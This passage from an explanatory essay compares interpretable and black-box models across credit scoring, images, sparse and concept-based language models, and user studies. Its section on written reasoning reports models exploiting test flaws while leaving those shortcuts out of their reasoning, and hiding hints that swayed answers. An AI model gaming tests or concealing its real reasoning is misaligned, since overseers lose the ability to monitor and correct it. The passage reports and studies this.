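Several maintainers of these benchmarks also develop models that compete in them, including AutoGluon, RealMLP and TabPFN. They disclose this and publish their code. The conflict of interest probably has little effect on the comparison between EBMs and LightGBM, since they built neither, but it is a reason to want independent tests of the foundation models' lead.

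### The FICO credit challenge

A result on loans is more useful to a lender than averages over dozens of datasets. In 2018 FICO released the records of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and challenged researchers to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and to explain the predictions. The organisers expected black-box models with separate explanations, but Rudin and a team at Duke University entered a two-layer additive model that people could read directly.

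The first layer sorts the features into ten groups by meaning, such as late payments or use of existing credit. Within each group, it adds up points for the features and converts the sum to a risk between 0 and 1. The second layer adds up the weighted group risks and converts the total to a probability.

In an invented example with two groups, an applicant's late payments add up to 0.4 and credit use adds up to −1.2. The curve σ converts these sums to risks of 0.60 and 0.23. With a constant of −2.5 and weights of 3 and 2, the final log-odds are −2.5 + 1.8 + 0.46 = −0.24, a probability of about 0.44. The applicant can see that late payments add much more to the log-odds than credit use does. If one fewer late payment lowered the first sum by 0.8, the risk for that group would fall to 0.40 and the final probability to about 0.30.

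This model has the same form as a neural network with one hidden layer, but it stays readable because each feature belongs to only one group and every group has a name, whereas an ordinary hidden unit mixes all the features. It is no longer additive but keeps most of its transparency. But one of the features was a risk score from an outside source, so a reader could see the score but not how it was calculated.

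The two-layer model was right for 73.8% of applicants, and the best black box for 73%. INSEAD Knowledge describes what is probably the same model as just under 1% *less* accurate than a black box. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Suppose the test set has 2,000 applicants and exactly one of the two models is right for 10% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √(0.1/2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so a lead of 0.8 points is only slightly more than one standard error.

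The white-box model therefore matched the black-box model's accuracy but may not have exceeded it. The much simpler GOSDT tree was about 72% accurate on the same data, only one or two percentage points lower. These results come from one dataset, with features that credit experts had already prepared. The gap might be larger for models built from raw bank transactions.

### Bicycle rentals, where the gap is large

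Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that a standard additive model does badly when it uses 13 features, such as the time and the weather, to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme will hire out. The table shows results for this dataset and three others, using root mean squared error for house prices and bicycle rentals (lower is better) and AUC for income and diabetes (higher is better).

| Model | House prices | Bicycle rentals | Income | Diabetes |
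|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM, one curve per feature | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 components | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs of features | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.929 | 0.831 |
| XGBoost | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.928 | 0.823 |

On the income and diabetes data, an EBM with one curve per feature does as well as XGBoost or slightly better. On bicycle rentals, its error is about two and a half times XGBoost's, probably because the effect of the hour differs between working days and days off, and a single curve can't fit both. XGBoost ran with default settings, so tuning might increase its lead.

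Adding pairs of features reduces the EBM's error to 49.4, which is still 22% above XGBoost's. The default in Koike's tests allows five pairs per feature, so a reader may have to examine up to 65 heat maps for this dataset in addition to the 13 curves. Koike argues that such plots are often too irregular to compare with what experts know, even though researchers call the model a glass box.

Koike's alternative is the bivariate additive model (BAM). Each of its components is a single smooth hill or hollow over two features. Eight numbers describe each component: one for the height, two for the centre, one for the angle, and four for how quickly it slopes away in each direction. Training chooses which pair of features each component uses. The program repeats training ten times from random starting points and keeps the version that fits the training data best.

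Koike gives an example of a model with three components that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first component raises the log-odds of survival for women in first class, the second lowers them for adults in third class, and the third raises them by a smaller amount for women travelling without a husband or siblings. For one passenger, the components contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. With a constant of −0.010, the log-odds are about −1.92 and the predicted chance of survival is 13%. The prediction is easy to explain because almost all of the log-odds come from the second component.

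On bicycle rentals, a reader can therefore choose a formula with an error of 142, 13 curves with an error of 100, 15 hills and hollows with an error of 66, or up to 78 plots with an error of 49. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* proposes another option, separate curves for working days and days off. BAM isn't always the better compromise. On house prices and income, it was less accurate than an EBM with one curve per feature, which most people would probably find just as easy to read.

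Whether the bicycle data show a serious trade-off depends on how simple a model must be to count as a white box. The error rises by about nine bicycles if a model with 78 plots counts, and by about 59 if only one curve per feature is allowed. None of the additive models in the table would qualify under the seven-element limit that Goethals and colleagues used.

### When a small gap matters to the people affected

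A lender uses one dataset, and the accuracy gap on it can differ from the average over 51 or 90 datasets. Most gaps are small and a few are very large, so the average may not be typical. The lender can measure this gap only by training both kinds of model on its own loans, preferably with the most recent year as the test set.

Even if two models are about equally accurate, the choice between them can affect many individuals. If the two models in the FICO comparison gave different answers for 10% of 10,000 applicants, then with accuracies of 73.8% and 73%, the white box would be correct for 540 of these 1,000 people and the black box for the other 460. Switching models would change the net number of correct decisions by only 80, but it would change the answer for all 1,000 people, and the benefit to some would not help those who lost by the switch.

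The gap in accuracy can also be small overall but large within a group. If a white box is one percentage point less accurate overall, and all the additional errors fall on 5% of applicants, then it is 20 points less accurate for them. This could happen to self-employed people, for example, if debt predicts repayment differently for them and the model has only one curve for debt. An additive model with a term for debt and employment together might remove most of the problem, but it would add one more plot. A black box can have the same problem, but the lender would have to find the pattern from the errors alone, since no curve would show it.

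The practical effect of a difference in AUC is even harder to judge. If a lender's model has an AUC of 0.882 instead of 0.887, it will put about five more pairs in the wrong order out of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower. The mistake changes neither decision if both people are well below the cut-off for refusal, but if the cut-off lies between them, the good borrower is refused a loan and the defaulter gets one. To measure the effect of the lower AUC, a lender should therefore count wrong refusals and wrong approvals at the cut-off it uses, separately for each group of applicants.

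## Accuracy and transparency in image and language models

An additive model predicts almost as well as the best black box on many tabular datasets, but no model small enough for a person to read comes close on photographs or raw text. One reason is that the labels for photographs and text are nearly certain, so there is little noise to mask a simple model's errors. The other is that a pixel has no stated meaning, unlike a column in a loan table.

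### Why small models fail on pixels

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a model 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A logistic regression could give each input a weight, but a reader could learn nothing from the weight on the red value at row 80, column 112, since that spot may show a chair in one photograph and a wall in the next. Fuseini and Alhassan Mumuni make this point in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and add that pixel values can vary without visibly changing the picture.

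The regression would also be inaccurate. If two neighbouring pixels can each be bright or dark, there is an edge between them when exactly one is bright. No GAM can represent this kind of rule, so a GAM on pixels can't detect an edge, let alone a chair. A decision tree can, but a path of nine questions uses only nine of the 150,528 inputs. Seet and colleagues think trees are less accurate than neural networks on images and language because each question concerns one feature, and single features are poorly defined in such data. They also point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information. But swapping the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture, so a model that treats each input separately ignores most of what the picture contains.

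Words are easier to model than pixels because they mean something on their own. A logistic regression on word counts can separate spam from ordinary mail fairly well. But it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because their word counts are identical.

Neural networks get around the problem by learning their own features. In an image network, early layers typically respond to edges, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. The last step is often a weighted sum of these learned features, which a person could understand if they knew what the features represented. Several designs try to give the features meanings that people can identify.

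### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, came from Rudin's group in 2019. It learned to recognise 200 species of bird and kept ten prototypes per species, each of them a patch of a training photograph. A new photograph goes through three steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers.
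2. For each prototype, the program finds the patch whose numbers are closest. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
3. The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities.

A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. The reader sees, for example, the new bird's head beside a known sparrow's head, with the number of points the match contributed.

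The group built ProtoPNet on six ordinary networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points higher to 3.5 points lower. Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%. The combined model has the same form as each of the three, just as an average of linear regressions is itself a linear regression, but a reader would have to consider 6,000 prototypes instead of 2,000.

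The weak point is the first step, which is still a black box. The network compares lists of numbers, so a match could depend on colour, texture or something no person would notice, though someone who sees two heads side by side will assume that the network matched them because they look alike. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues added noise to a bird photograph, too faint for people to see, and made a prototype of a head match the bird's belly. Compressing the image files also changed the similarities. The weighted sum at the end is calculated correctly, but the similarities it adds up may not be the ones a person sees in the images.

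### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck first predicts named concepts and then makes its decision from those alone. In the notation of Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a function φ turns the input x into concept values c, and a function ψ turns c into the prediction y. If ψ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts, such as "grey wing" or "hooked beak". Somebody has to label the training images with the correct concepts as well as the correct answers.

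Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tested it on the same 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds. A bottleneck network identified 80.1% when its two halves were trained together, and 76.0% when they were trained separately, with ψ learning from the correct concept labels. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis, the bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network. A doctor can also correct a wrong concept and see the grade change, which isn't possible with a network whose features are unnamed.

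A concept's output can carry information beyond the concept itself, which critics call leakage. For example, if the output for "grey wing" is 0.91 for most gulls and 0.97 for most terns, both values mean "yes", but ψ can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Joint training encourages this because any extra information in the decimals improves the final answer. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to report only whether a handwritten digit was a 4 or a 5, and found that the two outputs helped to predict whether *other* digits were odd or even. A correct label can therefore omit information that the model used in its decision. Leakage probably explains part of the difference between the bird models' accuracies of 80.1% and 76.0%, in which case the bottleneck's real effect is a loss closer to 6.5 points than to 2.4.

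These image networks are several years old, and stronger ones might narrow or widen the gaps in accuracy. For bird images, at least, transparency lowered accuracy by a few points, but the loss has so far been much larger for language models.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In a standard "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each unit takes input from hundreds or thousands of others. Publishing the weights gives outsiders access to the model but doesn't make these connections easier to understand.

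In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of the models' weights. After every training step, the program kept the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, ending at about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

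To measure whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a second program removed as many units as it could, by freezing them at their average values, while keeping the average loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The remaining units and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit for that task, and its size is the number of those weights. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense transformer that predicted code equally well.

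A person can follow the whole quotation-mark circuit, which has 12 units and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value there to determine whether the closing mark is single or double.

A second circuit allowed a better test of understanding than measuring circuit size. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long enough list should therefore dilute the average and cause a mistake. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the complete model made the predicted mistake, as did dense transformers of similar ability.

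For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of comparable ability. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But they couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes that limit as a challenge.

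Reading the circuits also took a researcher about a day for each of three tasks, which were chosen because they looked simple. A language model can do far more than 20 tasks, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Doubts about the circuits

Removing units can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then invented a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The removal program still found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten units.

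Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In the sentences used to find the circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were wrong nearly every time, so they must have used a different rule from the model.

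Drori blames the method of removing units, not sparse training. He set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values, which he suspects would have been more faithful. Using averages would also have given circuits of about 100 units for choosing a pronoun. Some of the apparent simplicity may therefore come from the procedure used to find the circuits.

Two later studies at least partly avoid choosing a task in advance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "in words about speaking". The rule passed if switching the weight back on only where the rule applied restored at least 75% of its effect, and switching it on everywhere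 else restored at most 25%. It also had to pass on text that the language model had never seen. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had passing rules in two sparse models, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. That is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable description. A passing rule also describes only *when* a weight matters, so a reader could know every rule and still be unable to work out a prediction.

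In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active units instead of the number of connections. Their model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 units in the main part of each layer, of which only eight can be active at each token. A language model described what activated a unit, based on examples, and then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would also activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for chance. The sparse model was eight times as wide as the dense one, which gives some idea of the overhead. For 14 of 15 sample predictions, at most 50 units were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's confidence in its answer, and the median was 12. If this held for larger models, the overhead would be much lower than for sparse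 weights, but children's stories are among the simplest kinds of natural language.

### A language model built around named concepts

The largest of these attempts is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It applies the concept bottleneck to language. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has about 33,000 concepts with labels, about 100,000 that it found during training, and a remainder for everything else. The score for each possible next token y is

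score(y) = c1 × w1(y) + … + cn × wn(y) + r(y)

where ck is how strongly concept k is present, wk(y) is how much that concept favours y, and r(y) is the contribution of the remainder. The decomposition is exact, so a user can see which concepts raised the score of a word, turn one down, and get different text.

Steerling beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two ordinary models of about its size, on average benchmark scores. In the later Guide Labs report, it scores within about 10% of the average for similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the concepts imposed a small penalty that stayed the same across that range. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, the penalty is far below the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues report.

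These results do not put Steerling near the strongest current models, since LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023. Steerling's training on 1.35 trillion tokens took about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, also from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, roughly 300 times as many. It is unknown whether the fixed penalty would stay the same at that scale.

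Steerling is also less transparent than the formula suggests. The concept module makes up only 4% of the parameters. Most of the rest belong to an ordinary transformer that calculates the values ck, and nobody can follow that calculation. A user might learn that the concept "clinical tone" raised the score of a word without learning why the model detected a clinical tone. Guide Labs reports that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token, but this figure includes the 100,000 concepts without human labels, so the share from named concepts could be much smaller. A complete list of contributions could have 133,000 terms, and the linear model with 500 features was already too long to simulate.

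Leakage is a possible problem here too. *Steerling-8B*, a short LessWrong forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, objects that training the concept values to agree with labels could make a model look interpretable without the named concepts causing its decisions. Steering is partial evidence against this, since changing a concept changes the text. But this doesn't prove that the concept matches its label, because a direction labelled "clinical tone" may also carry other information.

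### Written reasoning as a record of the computation

Many of the strongest models write out a long chain of reasoning in plain language before they answer. Unlike the readable path from input to output in a white-box model, this text may not show how the model reached its answer.

There is good reason to think that a language model's written reasoning helps it compute its answer. A transformer with 80 layers can perform at most 80 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore describes written reasoning as something that can serve as part of the computation, like the values inside the network.

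One way to check whether a model relies on written reasoning steps is to change them and see whether its answer changes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted mistakes into the written steps of mathematics problems for 13 models. Arithmetic errors cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, so those models clearly depended on the text. Larger models lost less accuracy. They may have corrected the errors or relied less on the text, but we can't tell which from the drop in accuracy. Adding unnecessary steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%, even for the smallest models.

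But written reasoning that affects a model's answer can still omit the fact that decided it, even if each step is sensible. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

Training also affects what the text contains. Developers usually reward or penalize a reasoning model only for its final answer, so training shapes the written reasoning only indirectly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. One such shortcut is exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%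 at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model's reasoning included 89. At the end there would be 126, and the reasoning would include 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a decline of about 10%, while the actual number rose by 26%.

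This was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts, because they stayed roughly level in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to it. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut earned less reward, so training made such reasoning rarer, whether or not the model also used the shortcut less. This could happen without the model planning to conceal anything.

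A white-box model can't fail in this way. The computer multiplies by the 0.8 displayed in the loan formula, so any penalty that changed the displayed number would also change the predictions. Written reasoning is only loosely tied to the computation that produces it, and training can change one without the other, so it is better treated as fallible evidence of that computation. If the text describes a shortcut, the model has probably considered one. If the text mentions none, that is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the training. Suppose the model takes shortcuts in 10% of its solutions and never mentions one that it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, a solution whose reasoning mentions none has about a 1.2% chance of containing one. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance is 3.9%, which is still below the 10% risk before reading the text.

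An outsider usually can't tell which of these situations applies without the developer's training records. Anthropic's reward process has also reached the written reasoning, as Google's did. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward signal for its Mythos model and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google's run can't show how much the error changed those models.

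Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports from September that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual written sequence. Such models generally pass their internal values through the same layers several times before producing a token. This removes the limit of 80 layers' worth of steps, so a model could use unreadable numbers for reasoning it previously had to write out.

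## Whether people understand white-box models better

People can misunderstand a model even when they can see its real computation, so only experiments with people can show whether white boxes are easier to understand. Black boxes often come with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. The useful comparison is therefore between a white box and a black box with such an explanation.

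### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

One widely used method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It explains one prediction at a time with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box only for similar cases. The program works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case.
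2. It runs the black box on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, π = e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted outputs.

Fitting the linear model g to the black box f means minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z. A smaller sum means the surrogate has higher fidelity, which is how closely it matches the black box near the case.

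Suppose an applicant has two late payments, and a black-box model gives the probabilities of default below. This invented example varies only the number of late payments and uses round weights to keep the arithmetic short.

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Local surrogate | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

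The surrogate adds about 13 percentage points of risk for each late payment, but the black box adds 28 for the second and 4 for the third. Removing one late payment would therefore help this applicant more than twice as much as the explanation suggests. Ignoring the two outer columns would raise the surrogate's slope only to 16 points, because a straight line can't fit a steep rise followed by a nearly flat stretch. The surrogate's typical weighted error is about 7 points, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this kind. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing the copies at random creates uncertainty, so two runs may give somewhat different reasons for the same applicant.

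Even a rough surrogate can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would probably do much worse on posts from elsewhere, but its held-out score did not reveal this.

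A global surrogate imitates the black box on all cases at once. An analyst might train a seven-question tree to predict the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes, then measure fidelity as the share of new cases on which the two models agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy. If a black box is right about 82% of applicants and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. A surrogate with high fidelity can also be useless as an explanation. If the black box approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 90% fidelity but doesn't explain any of the refusals.

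### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation of a black-box model would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

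Even a surrogate that matches nearly every output can misdescribe the computation. Rudin describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but doesn't use race. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule that predicts an arrest because the person is Black. A judge who took this rule as the model's reason would be misled. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

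Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept the first half of the dilemma. They write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model, and they ask only that it be faithful near the case being explained.

The second half is easier to dispute, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. For example, a statement that one fewer late payment would have led to approval covers only two of the model's inputs, but the lender can confirm it by running the model on both. Rudin's dilemma is therefore a strong objection to a surrogate, which stands in for the whole model, but a weaker one to a single statement that someone can check against the black box.

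Such partial accounts are useful only if the user first says what they want to know. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* illustrates this with an XGBoost model trained on 20 noise features unrelated to the outcome. Shapley values showed that the model relied on these features. Shuffling the features in the test data showed that none improved its accuracy. Both results were correct, but an analyst who had asked only which features were "important" would have got two conflicting answers.

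A partial account can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affected a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which pixels mattered, but not how the network used them to reach the label.

### A test with teachers and property workers

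In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared readable models with black boxes by testing 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education models predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of high school. The housing models predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

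Each participant saw one white box, which was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. They also saw one black box, a random forest, either with or without a chart of Shapley values from a program called SHAP. For every model, participants received a summary of how important each feature was overall. They then did two tasks per model:

- They predicted how the model would classify a particular student or house.
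- They saw another case with the model's output, and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

Neither task showed a significant difference between white boxes and black boxes, with 160 observations for each kind of model in each field. The p-values were 0.30 in both fields for predicting the output, and 0.09 and 0.11 for naming the feature. But participants in both fields rated the white boxes as significantly more confusing.

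People had the most trouble with the decision tree in the naming task. In the housing survey, its 76 users split mainly between living area (30), size above ground (24) and the house's grade (20), so at most 30 of them can have been right. The house's grade was chosen by 71 of the 84 people with the linear formula and 75 of the 88 with the SHAP chart. Bell and colleagues report that many tree users wrongly named the feature at the root, where the first question is, or one at the end of a branch. The feature at the root is not necessarily the most important. For example, a tree might test late payments first and then the debt ratio on every branch, in which case the debt ratio could matter more overall.

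The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. If about 70% of answers in each group were right and the groups were independent, the difference between two groups of 160 observations would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a moderate advantage for either kind of model could have gone unnoticed.

The tasks may also have tested something other than understanding the model. Participants could name the most important feature by reading the summary, which they received even for the black box. In the other task, a teacher could ignore the model and predict from the student's grades whether the student would fail. That prediction would often match the output of any reasonably accurate model. Some participants also misread the naming task and looked for the feature that mattered most for the particular student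 or house they were considering.

Combining the results for the two white boxes, and for the two versions of the black box, hides some opposite findings. In education, people predicted the output best with the black box that had no SHAP chart. In housing, people with that version did significantly worse than people with the tree, and people with the SHAP version did best. These results don't favour white boxes or black boxes in general.

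Bell and colleagues suspect information overload. About a third of the time, participants reported being confused, and in education those who were confused were generally worse at predicting the output. But some people may have found the exercise hard, which would explain both their confusion and their wrong answers.

They also conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate model and the easiest to explain. In housing, however, XGBoost had the largest lead over the white boxes. Of the quarter of houses it scored highest, 85% were above the price threshold, compared with 78% for the best white box. Participants saw the random forest, which also reached 78%, so the survey doesn't show how well people would understand XGBoost.

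### Clear models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of presentation more cleanly, because everyone in an experiment saw the same predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. The model had either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, even when the model used only two.

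In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its prediction, while those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Showing a short formula therefore made the model easier to simulate, but showing a slightly longer one seems to have made it harder.

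People understood the clear two-feature model better than the eight-feature black box, but they departed from its predictions about as much. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had just copied the model. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

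More surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its mistakes less than people with the black box did. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the weights had all the information they needed to notice the problem, but they still adjusted the price less. The result was the same in the second experiment, where the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to typical US levels.

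In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disadvantage. The weights may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People with the clear model were also better at guessing its inflated prediction, and that guess may have pulled up their own estimate.

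The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people with the clear model still corrected the error less. This suggests that distraction is at least part of the cause. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the prediction more, and those with the clear model no longer differed significantly from those with the black box. The harm seems to come from how the software presents a clear model, so a designer may be able to prevent it.

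These results weaken one argument for accepting a slightly less accurate white box, which is that loan officers will catch enough of its errors to make up the difference. Seeing the formula may not help them catch errors. They might catch more if they judged each application before seeing the prediction, or if the software flagged unusual applicants, but both measures could also help people who use a black box.

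### How explainable a model seems, and what people would pay for it

Many papers rank types of model on a curve, from accurate but unexplainable neural networks to explainable but inaccurate linear models. Rudin points out that a well-known version, from the US defence research agency DARPA, was not based on data and had no scale on its axes.

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested such a curve with users. They compared the accuracy of five kinds of model with how explainable people found them: linear regressions, decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles and deep neural networks. The trade-off was "much less gradual" than the curve implies, and it varied with factors such as the complexity of the data. The shorter conference paper *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* reached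 the same conclusion from four datasets covering low-stakes and high-stakes uses. A developer therefore can't assume that moving one place along the curve will make a model noticeably easier for users to understand.

In a second experiment, Herm and colleagues found that adding explanations to a complex model could make it seem more explainable, but how much depended on the type of explanation. Ratings of how explainable a model seems may help predict whether employees will accept it. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because people can feel they understand a model without being able to predict its output.

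Whether people prefer white-box models is a separate question from whether they understand them better. In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) asked 154 people, mostly computer science or business students, how much accuracy they would give up for a readable rule. Each person answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit or reoffending. For each question, they saw the estimated accuracy of a rule and a black box, then chose between them.

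About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box. At a loss of 5%, roughly another 20% of participants switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. These losses are relative, so if the black box is right 82% of the time, a 4% loss means the rule is right about 79% of the time, and a 25% loss means about 62%. For a lender choosing between a black box at 82% and a white box at 80%, the loss is well within the range that most participants accepted.

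The sharp drop between 4% and 5% may not be a real threshold. Pan and colleagues used only 18 different questions, so the drop could reflect which rules happened to appear at each level. The participants also had no personal stake in the decisions. An applicant might give up less accuracy if the black box would have approved the loan, or more if the rule made it possible to challenge a refusal.

### From short tasks to auditors and experts

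Post-hoc explanations have not clearly helped people make better decisions either. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 online participants to each estimate how likely 30 real defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Some participants saw only the defendant's details, some also saw a risk score from boosted trees, and others saw the score with an explanation, which was either a list of influential features or a set of changes that would have reversed the result. The two kinds of explanation improved different aspects of people's judgement, but neither improved accuracy, fairness and reliability all at once.

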